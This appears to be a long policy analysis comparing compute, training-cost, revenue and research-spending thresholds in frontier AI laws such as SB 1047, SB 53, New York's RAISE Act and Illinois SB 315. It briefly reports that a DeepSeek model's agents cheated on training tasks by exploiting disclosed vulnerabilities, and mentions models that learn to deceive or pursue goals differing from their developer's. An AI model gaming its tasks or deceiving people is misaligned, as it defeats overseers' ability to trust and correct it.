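
| Test | Without extended reasoning | With maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 72.9% | 90.1% |
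| University-run maths competition (HMMT, February 2026) | 31.7% | 95.2% |
| Very hard maths problems (Apex) | 0.4% | 38.3% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 59.1% | 67.9% |

The extra computation is tiny compared with training. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a billionth of what it took to train the model. Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

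Additional reasoning brings diminishing benefits. Raising V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 improved its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and made its output about 2.5 times longer, but most of the improvement came well before the top setting. Even so, an evaluator who tested a model only in its quick mode could badly underestimate what a patient attacker would get from it. The test result might also be out of date a year later, when the same attacker could afford much more reasoning.

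### Narrow models trained on biological data

A model trained on DNA, RNA or protein sequences can become useful to biologists without learning to write essays or code, so its training compute is a poor guide to how its capabilities compare with a chatbot's. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP might be very large for a biological model but would be modest for a general language model.

President Biden's 2023 order dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general figure. Based on Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100 chip, about 44 A100s running at full speed for twelve weeks could reach that threshold. Many research groups could afford this. Academic groups can also follow the leaders in this field. A small team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein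 structures, within seven months of its release.

The separate threshold disappeared when President Trump revoked the order, and neither the AI Act's general-purpose rules nor SB 53 replaced it. Both apply to models that can do many kinds of task, so a model that only designs proteins would fall outside them even at 10²⁷ FLOP. Lowering the general thresholds wouldn't change this. A legislature that wanted to cover such models would need a separate definition, as the order had. It would also need a criterion besides compute, because compute alone can't distinguish the few models that could help someone design a dangerous virus from the many that are ordinary research tools.

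### DeepSeek's models and the thresholds

DeepSeek has published enough about its models for outsiders to estimate their pre-training compute. They are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the usual formula should count the active parameters only. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

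6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, V3 was the best open pretrained model of its time and used about a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, which performed as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10²⁴ FLOP in total, against a speculative 4×10²⁵ for o1. These figures would put o1 above the EU threshold and R1 below it.

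V4-Pro, from 2026, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's own tests placed V4-Pro close to leading American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished, and judged V4-Pro to be similar to GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. V4-Pro solved 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI's result is the better guide, because developers can choose tests that favor their own models. Even by CAISI's estimate, a model with about 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training was roughly as capable as the best systems of the previous summer, and anyone could download it.

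V4.1-Flash needed less than half as much. It has 16 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens:

6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Before post-training, V4.1-Flash performed about as well as V4-Pro on many tests, although it was clearly worse at recalling facts. After post-training, it scored 15.3% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 5.4% for V4-Pro and 33.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. While V4.1-Flash was still in training, its agents sometimes used recently disclosed vulnerabilities to cheat on their tasks. A regulator looking for models that could help with cyberattacks would surely want to know about it, even though its pre-training compute is less than half the EU threshold.

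V4.1-Flash also beats some models that probably took more compute to train. Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, released two months earlier, has 104 billion active parameters, so its training would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as V4-Pro trained on. In DeepSeek's comparison, V4.1-Flash beats Kimi K3 on several programming and command-line tests, though it does worse on difficult academic questions.

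### Which computation the laws count

The DeepSeek estimates cover only pre-training compute, but the laws count other compute too. The wording of the EU's Recital 111 is broad enough to include reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model.

Post-training compute could decide whether the EU presumes that V4-Pro poses systemic risk. The model's pre-training falls about 3×10²³ FLOP short of the 10²⁵ threshold, so post-training equal to just over 3% of pre-training would put it over. The formula behind this estimate is also approximate and leaves out some of the computation for processing long texts. V4-Pro is therefore probably above the threshold, but DeepSeek hasn't published the figure needed to confirm this. V4.1-Flash is much further below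 the threshold in pre-training, and would reach it only if post-training took more compute than pre-training.

The computation that users pay for when they run a finished model does not count as training under either law. A developer could stop training just below a threshold, let users buy longer reasoning, and face no extra duties for the improvement.

Distillation is harder to classify. Both laws count the compute used to train the student model, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but neither provision mentions the compute that trained the teacher. Epoch AI notes that researchers usually leave out the teacher's compute too, which makes distilled models look remarkably efficient. But if it were included, a tiny model that had learned even a little from a single leading system would be assigned all of that system's training compute.

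It can be unclear which training compute counts toward a model, even within one company. In the last stage of post-training, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash learned from more than 40 teacher models, some from different stages of development. A regulator could reasonably count the compute used in the reinforcement learning that produced those teachers, since its purpose was to improve the final model. DeepSeek could reply that they were separate models.

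### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds would fail to govern risk. Cohere, which has an interest in the rules because it develops models, set out her argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

Hooker's first objection is that compute is a poor proxy for capability, because data quality, architecture and post-training matter too. Cohere's paper cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which did better than the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. But this example compares parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for Hooker's point, because it outperformed a model that used about ten times more compute.

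She also objects that capability is a poor proxy for risk, which depends on what the training data contained, where people use the model and how well its safeguards work. Cohere argues that regulators in other fields set thresholds on quantities with a clear, well-tested link to harm, such as a baby's birth weight. Nobody has established such a link for training compute, so a compute threshold could direct scrutiny to the wrong models.

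Cohere also complained that the thresholds were so high that probably no model at the time met them, but dozens now exceed the EU's.

Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds an economic argument. American banking law imposes stricter rules on banks with more capital, but banks generally want to grow anyway. AI companies, by contrast, already want to reduce their compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. The article argues that legislators then have two bad options. If they raise the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, they cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave the threshold unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry.

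Cohere itself suggested thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other criteria alongside compute. Much of the critique is therefore compatible with using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. It is a much stronger objection to a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe.

### New dangers and old ones

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that models trained with more compute still tend to lead at any given time. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). After reviewing how laboratories with less compute compete, Epoch AI concluded that efficiency probably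 can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The largest model isn't always the best, as Grok 4 shows, but a threshold only needs to be low enough to include the best model.

Efficiency gains also improve the most capable models. The International AI Safety Report says that training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year. If methods also become 10× more efficient each year, a developer with a fixed budget has the equivalent of ten times as much compute after a year, while one that keeps up with the largest training runs has fifty times as much. The smaller developer therefore catches up with the previous year's leader while falling further behind the current one.

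Some innovations help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of language model. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3×10¹⁶. The paper attributes most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, the headline rates of progress may exaggerate how quickly capabilities become cheap for small developers. For models around 10²³ FLOP, the first paper's results imply an efficiency gain of only 2.23× a year, so a tenfold reduction in compute would take almost three years. However, its experiments were tiny, and the researchers had to extrapolate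 across five orders of magnitude. They also left out post-training, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

These replies make a good case for using compute to decide which models to test for new dangers. If an AI system becomes able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the first such system will probably be a general model trained with enough compute to exceed the threshold. A distilled model can't be the first, because distillation needs a teacher model that already has the ability. Testing the models trained with the most compute should therefore reveal a new danger while only a few companies have models that pose it, and give everyone else some months to prepare.

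But the replies are much weaker when a danger has already appeared and models need less and less compute to pose it. Once 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to build a model that can help with a biological weapon, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does not cover that model, even if larger models are far more capable. Companies may still test some of these models voluntarily, but the threshold no longer requires them to.

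Defenders can also argue that legislators are free to move the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that they would have to lower it to keep covering a known danger. At Epoch AI's central rate, the EU would need to lower its threshold for systemic risk from 10²⁵ to 10²³ within two years. It would then equal the threshold the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and the two classes would be nearly the same. If the threshold had to fall by 3× a year, this would take about four years.

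A threshold can't keep falling indefinitely, either. *The Closing Window* warns that regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A single A100, a data-centre chip, can perform about 10²² operations in a year at full speed. If the compute needed for a capability fell tenfold each year, one that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP would come within that chip's reach after four years. That may never happen, because compression has limits. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. There is less reason to rely on that limit for a narrow hazardous skill.

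## Training cost and revenue as triggers: SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The American state laws combine a compute threshold with a financial test. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act based the financial test on the cost of training the model. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted base it on the developer's revenue. The two tests can give opposite results for the same developer, because revenue covers the whole company rather than a single model.

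### SB 1047: what the training run would cost to rent

SB 1047 applied to what it called a "covered model". According to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a newly trained model had to meet two conditions:

- its training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- that computation cost more than $100 million.

The developer had to reasonably assess the cost using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The figure was therefore the cost of renting the computation, even for a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount. Salaries and data did not count. Because the price was fixed when training began, a developer could work out in advance whether the law would apply, and a later fall in prices could not exempt the model.

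The calculation looks like this:

training cost ≈ (operations ÷ useful operations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

Suppose, in round numbers, that a chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It gets through 1.44×10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a model at the compute threshold needs about 69 million chip-hours:

(10²⁶ ÷ 1.44×10¹⁸) × $2 ≈ $139 million

A model just above 10²⁶ operations would therefore be covered. If the rental price fell to $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost $97 million and would not be covered. At $1, a model would need 1.44×10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million. The cost test would have loosened as computation became cheaper, and a little further because the bill raised the dollar figure each year with inflation.

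California's Government Operations Agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027, but according to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it could not have changed the dollar figures. That would have limited its ability to bring more efficient models under the law. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations would have covered very few of them, since a run of that size costs about $14 million at the prices above, well below the bill's cost threshold.

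SB 1047 would have explicitly required developers to test their models. Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill also imposed duties before training, such as writing a safety protocol and being able to shut the model down. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

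Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it ignored smaller models that might prove just as dangerous.

### SB 53: basic duties and heavier ones

SB 53, the 2025 successor, dropped the cost test and asked about the developer's income instead. The enacted text in AGORA builds up its coverage from three definitions:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
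- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A rich company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

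| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it yearly |
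| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Models used inside the company | No separate duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | No materially false claims about catastrophic risk | No materially false claims about following the framework |
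| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | None under the Act's penalty section | Up to $1 million per violation |

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to test its model for serious risks or say whether it has. The report it must publish resembles a product label more than a safety assessment. The Act's penalty section does not apply to it even if it publishes nothing, although an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

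Large frontier developers don't have a direct testing duty either. Their framework must describe, among other things, how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so one that promises a biological-weapons evaluation and skips it can face a penalty. They can keep these obligations small by promising very little.

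SB 53 is best understood as a publication duty that makes a large company's own promises about testing enforceable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill similarly in September 2025, writing that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

### How the revenue test reached $500 million

Until July 2025, SB 53 applied to any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed by 16 July to add a second condition of annual revenue above $100 million, according to an analysis of that date by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

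The committee's main reason was to avoid overburdening start-ups. It took the figure from Anthropic, which had used it earlier that month when describing its proposal for a transparency law. The committee also presented the amendment as a response to *The California Report*, which had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate.

This second reason is weak, because adding a revenue test doesn't make compute a better measure of risk. The same report called thresholds based on general facts about the developer "generally undesirable", because small organisations can build influential and risky models.

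The amendments of 5 September raised the figure to $500 million and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's September analysis lists the new figure among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" and offers no calculation to support it.

It also created the lower tier of duties. Under the July version, a developer below the revenue threshold had no duties, whatever models it had trained. The final version therefore increased the duties of some small developers and reduced those of mid-sized ones. A company with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue went from no duties to the basic ones, and one with $300 million went from the full set to the basic ones.

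The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to the bill's size test. Their joint letter, which the committee quotes, asked for a focus on "model risk, not developer size" and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with highly capable models. The associations represent large technology companies, which would lose little if the rule also covered their smaller rivals. Anthropic, itself a large developer, supported the bill and defended the exemption for smaller companies, arguing that they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

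Neither argument applies well to the revenue test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is so far below California's compute threshold that it would almost certainly fall outside SB 53 even if DeepSeek earned billions. Anthropic's claim may be true of small companies in general, but the revenue test only affects companies that have already trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

### New York's cost test and its clause on distilled models

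New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 with a cost test similar to SB 1047's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted only the final training run in "compute cost", at the average published US price of cloud compute when training started. Specifying published US prices left the developer slightly less room to choose a convenient average.

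A model could qualify as a frontier model in either of two ways:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million;
- its developer made it by distilling a model of that kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The Act defined distillation as supervised training that uses a larger model, or its output, to give a smaller one similar or equivalent capabilities. At first sight, this clause deals with cheap copies, because a distilled model could be covered after a training run costing a twentieth of the threshold for other models, with no minimum number of operations.

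But the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a leading company's model would have a frontier model, but it would have to make sixteen more at the same cost before the duties applied. A company that had trained a full-scale frontier model had necessarily spent more than $100 million already. The clause would therefore have mostly covered smaller models distilled by large developers, and hardly ever those distilled by small ones.

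The Act also excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. This exclusion would presumably not have covered a university's work on a model for commercial sale. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient took on the duties.

The duties were close to SB 1047's. A large developer needed a written safety protocol with a detailed procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to put the protocol into practice before deployment, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and withhold any model whose deployment would create such a risk. This amounts to a testing duty, though SB 1047 stated its duty more directly. The text had no audit requirement, although California's committee described one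 in its July analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts had included third-party audits.

### New York adopts California's definitions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with definitions that match SB 53's almost word for word, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, for a large frontier developer.

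The National Law Review attributes the switch from cost to revenue to Hochul wanting a common benchmark with California. A company that operates in both states benefits because it only has to work out its status once. But consistency is not evidence that revenue was the better test, and New York in effect adopted a number that California had reached by negotiation.

The amendments to the RAISE Act removed the distillation clause, the duty to keep repeatable test records, and the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Like SB 53, the amended Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, while smaller frontier developers only have to provide a basic report on each model.

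The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, is still stricter than California's law in some respects. It gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A large developer's framework must describe its practices "in detail". Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of its running costs. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original Act.

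The exemption for universities changed too. It now applies to the whole Act, because developers below the revenue threshold also have some duties. It covers only accredited institutions in New York State, and only for academic research. Empire AI, a public research computing consortium, is also exempt. SB 53 has no exemption for universities, though few could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

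### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

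The Illinois Act's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later and apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

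The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and does not have to test the model, so a developer could pass with weak tests. The audit is still valuable because without it the state would depend heavily on the developer's own account of whether it kept its promises.

| Law or bill | Money test, in addition to 10²⁶ operations | Must the developer test? | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
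| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training cost above $100 million | Yes, before release | Yearly |
| RAISE Act as passed | Training cost above $100 million; separate rule for distilled models | Yes, through its safety protocol | None |
| SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Only as its own framework provides | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Only as its own framework provides | None |
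| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Mainly as its own framework provides | Yearly from 2028, above $500 million |

### Why the revenue test can only remove developers

The heavier duties in the three state laws apply to developers that have both a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million. Because developers must meet both conditions, adding a revenue test to a compute test can exempt some developers but cannot bring in new ones, and raising the revenue figure can only exempt more.

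A revenue test therefore does nothing about hazardous models below the compute threshold. It can reduce the number of harmless models that the law covers, but it does this well only if the models it removes are less hazardous than those that remain. The committee's analyses contain no evidence that they are. Two models trained in the same way with the same compute would pose similar dangers in the wrong hands, even if one developer had a thousand times the other's revenue.

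Revenue could be a rough guide to how many people use a model, and more users mean more chances for misuse. But a company that gives its model away can reach a huge audience without earning any revenue from it.

*The California Report* objects that developer-based thresholds might bring in massive companies from other industries that are merely exploring AI. A law based on revenue alone would do that, but SB 53 also requires a certain amount of training compute. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is well beyond exploring AI.

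### The case for using revenue

Supporters of a revenue test can argue that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year in staff, legal work and evaluations. That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but half of revenue for one earning $10 million. Paying it would leave the smaller company with less to spend on catching up with established competitors, and might make investors less willing to fund it.

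The compute threshold already tends to select wealthy developers, as Heim and Koessler noted, which weakens this argument. At the prices used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $139 million, and $5 million is less than 4% of that. The argument will become stronger if computation gets much cheaper. At a tenth of the price, the same run would cost about $14 million, and companies with modest funding could reach the threshold.

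Revenue is also a fairly certain test. Most companies already have to calculate it for their accounts and taxes, and what counts as revenue is less open to dispute than what counts as compute. Listed companies publish their revenue, so outsiders can check it. Because the test uses the previous calendar year, a developer's status stays the same from January to December.

That certainty is less helpful when a developer is planning a model. A developer that starts training in mid-2027 for release in 2028 can estimate its compute quite well, but its duties on release will depend on revenue for a year that is only half over. A start-up with fast-growing sales may not be able to predict which duties will apply.

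Finally, a revenue test gives new companies time to train a frontier model, find customers and build a compliance team before the heavier duties begin. SB 53's findings in AGORA include the related aim of not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test goes further, because it also exempts small companies from those duties when their models are at the frontier.

Companies are unlikely to try to evade the revenue test. A developer may have good commercial reasons to train with less compute, but few would turn away customers to keep revenue under $500 million. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, which rules out the easiest way to look smaller on paper, moving revenue to a related company.

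### What revenue leaves out

The revenue test counts all of a company's income, including income unrelated to AI. Suppose a car manufacturer and a specialist AI company train equally capable models above 10²⁶ operations. The car manufacturer has the heavier duties because its car sales put it over the revenue threshold, while the specialist avoids them because it earns only $400 million. This matters little if the aim is to identify companies that can afford to comply, since revenue from cars can pay for tests too, but it is a problem if revenue is meant to indicate how important or dangerous a company's AI work is.

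The delay is more serious. Suppose a company releases its first frontier model in October 2027 and immediately earns $100 million a month. Its revenue for 2027 is $300 million, so it does not count as large in 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, fifteen months after the release, having earned $1.5 billion. By then it will probably have replaced the model, perhaps more than once. A cost test applies to the model from the day training begins.

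Revenue thresholds also miss companies funded by investors. A developer can raise billions of dollars, hire hundreds of researchers and train a leading model before it sells anything. It can afford to test, but the state laws treat it like a company with little money because investment doesn't count as revenue.

This gap is particularly awkward for the rules on internal use. A company with no product may keep its most capable model on its own machines, using it to write code and run experiments. The risk then comes largely from what the model does inside the company. SB 53 addresses that risk by requiring regular summaries to the state, but only from large frontier developers, so a company that has no customers and uses its model only internally doesn't have to send them.

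The older cost tests handled these cases better, even though the dollar threshold came to represent more computing power as chips improved. They were tied to the model, applied immediately and did not depend on sales. If legislators want a size test to show who can pay for testing, the developer's recent spending on the model is more relevant than the whole company's revenue last year.

### The four developers under the state laws

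The costs below again use an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. The last column covers SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315, which have the same thresholds.

| Developer | Revenue | Training cost | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | Current state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | $20 billion | $694 million | Must test | Must test | Heavier duties |
| Funded start-up | $10 million | $278 million | Must test | Must test | Basic duties only |
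| Small open-weight lab | $30 million | $28 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| University group | None | $1.4 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The established company meets every threshold. Under the current laws it must publish a framework, follow it and summarise its risk assessments, and Illinois will also require an audit. SB 1047 would have imposed a firmer obligation to test than the current laws do.

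The small open-weight lab and the university group both used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so their revenue makes no difference. The EU would presume that the lab's model needs testing, but no American state would. The original RAISE Act's distillation clause would not have covered the university group, even if the group had distilled its model from a frontier model, because its training run cost less than $5 million, it had spent less than $100 million in total, and it was doing academic research.

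Only the start-up's position depends on which measure of size the law uses. Its training run cost nearly three times SB 1047's threshold, and would have cost more than $100 million at any rental price above about 72 cents an hour. Its revenue is a fiftieth of the current threshold, and would have been below even the original threshold of $100 million. The start-up must therefore publish its model's release date and supported languages, but it doesn't have to test the model for catastrophic risks, even though the tests would use a tiny part of its $2 billion research budget.

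## Research spending as the trigger

The funded start-up spends $2 billion a year on research but counts as a small company under the state laws' revenue tests. A trigger based on research spending would count a developer's spending on AI whether the money came from customers or investors. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a detailed case for such a trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball also wrote Hyperdimensional's article against compute thresholds.

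They argue that frontier AI law should regulate companies, which they call entities, more than individual models or the ways people use them. They are wary of rules on use because a user can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

Under their proposal, a fact about the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, would trigger the duties. These would concern how the company trains, tests, guards and uses all of its models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and the sample has no compute threshold.

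### Risks that arise outside any one model

Some serious risks have little to do with a particular model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithm badly and loses it to a foreign government. Another developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. Testing a finished model would not reveal these failures.

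Models can also be more dangerous when used together. Suppose a company has a very capable agent that lacks information on making biological weapons, and a much weaker model trained on unpublished data about them. Each might pass its own tests, but the agent could get the missing information from the weaker model. A company might also use a model whose goals differ from the company's to train new models or monitor for intruders, so one failure could spread through everything the company builds.

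American law already treats banks and drugs differently for a similar reason. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They approve each drug because a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks.

The comparison suits closed models, which the developer continues to run, change and monitor. An open-weight model is closer to the drug, because better management at its developer doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

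The larger problem is that these examples concern what duties a law should impose, not which developers it should cover. A law could use training compute to decide which developers it covers and then regulate everything those developers do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and describe as a sensible intermediate step a law that would impose company-wide duties on anyone who had trained a single model with 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 already works partly this way, since it requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. The examples are therefore a good reason to regulate companies' conduct, but they give little reason to prefer spending to compute as the trigger.

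### Whether spending is a steadier measure than compute

The case for spending over compute depends more on how quickly each measure goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI improved o1 through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, whereas many people had expected the next leading model to be much larger than GPT-4. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at maths and coding, although its training almost certainly took less compute than SB 1047's threshold.

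They also list questions that a legislature would have to answer before anyone could count training compute:

- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the computation used to run it count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law also cover new models that use the design but fall below the threshold?

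Each question has several reasonable answers. States might choose different ones, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Developers could exploit the uncertainty to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to spend their time auditing training runs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier, and their budgets, to change more slowly than the models. Legislators without technical training can also follow budgets more easily than models. A company-based law could avoid defining a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. It could require a developer to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities it had found in its systems, and any decision made in between that was likely to add a substantial new capability or risk.

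But a spending trigger needs definitions too. The sample wording covers research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase that lawyers could dispute for years. Accountants would have to decide how to divide the cost of chips that train a model one week and serve customers the next, or the salary of an engineer who works on both a frontier model and a search engine.

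A company might also split its research budget among several subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law all have ways of treating related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for a company that relabels some of its research as product development, since that wouldn't require a new subsidiary.

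Outsiders would find such relabelling hard to detect. A listed company publishes its total research spending, but this may include much besides frontier AI, and a private start-up may publish nothing. Revenue is easier to verify. But a developer can predict its spending more easily than its revenue, because it sets its own research budget and can't be sure how much customers will buy.

A dollar threshold can also become too loose or too strict over time. Cheaper computation would loosen it, as with SB 1047's cost test, while growing budgets across the industry would bring in companies well behind the leaders. Legislators would still have to review the figure, though perhaps less often than a compute threshold.

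### Cheap models from small developers

Spending is a good way to identify frontier developers only if frontier models are expensive to build. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of building these systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted five to ten American firms doing so. A high spending threshold would let a regulator with few technical experts concentrate on those firms and leave start-ups alone.

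A research-spending trigger covers small but capable models, such as o1-mini, that a compute trigger misses, but only if their developer spends more than the threshold. A company that spends less has no testing duties under this trigger, however capable its models are.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves. If models well behind the frontier could help many people to make biological weapons, they write, company-based regulation might not be adequate. They would still want it for the new dangers of the most advanced systems, but on the remaining risks they admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They consider three:

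- **A second set of company-based rules** for the developers of a particular type of hazardous model. This would work only while there were few such developers, which they doubt would last.
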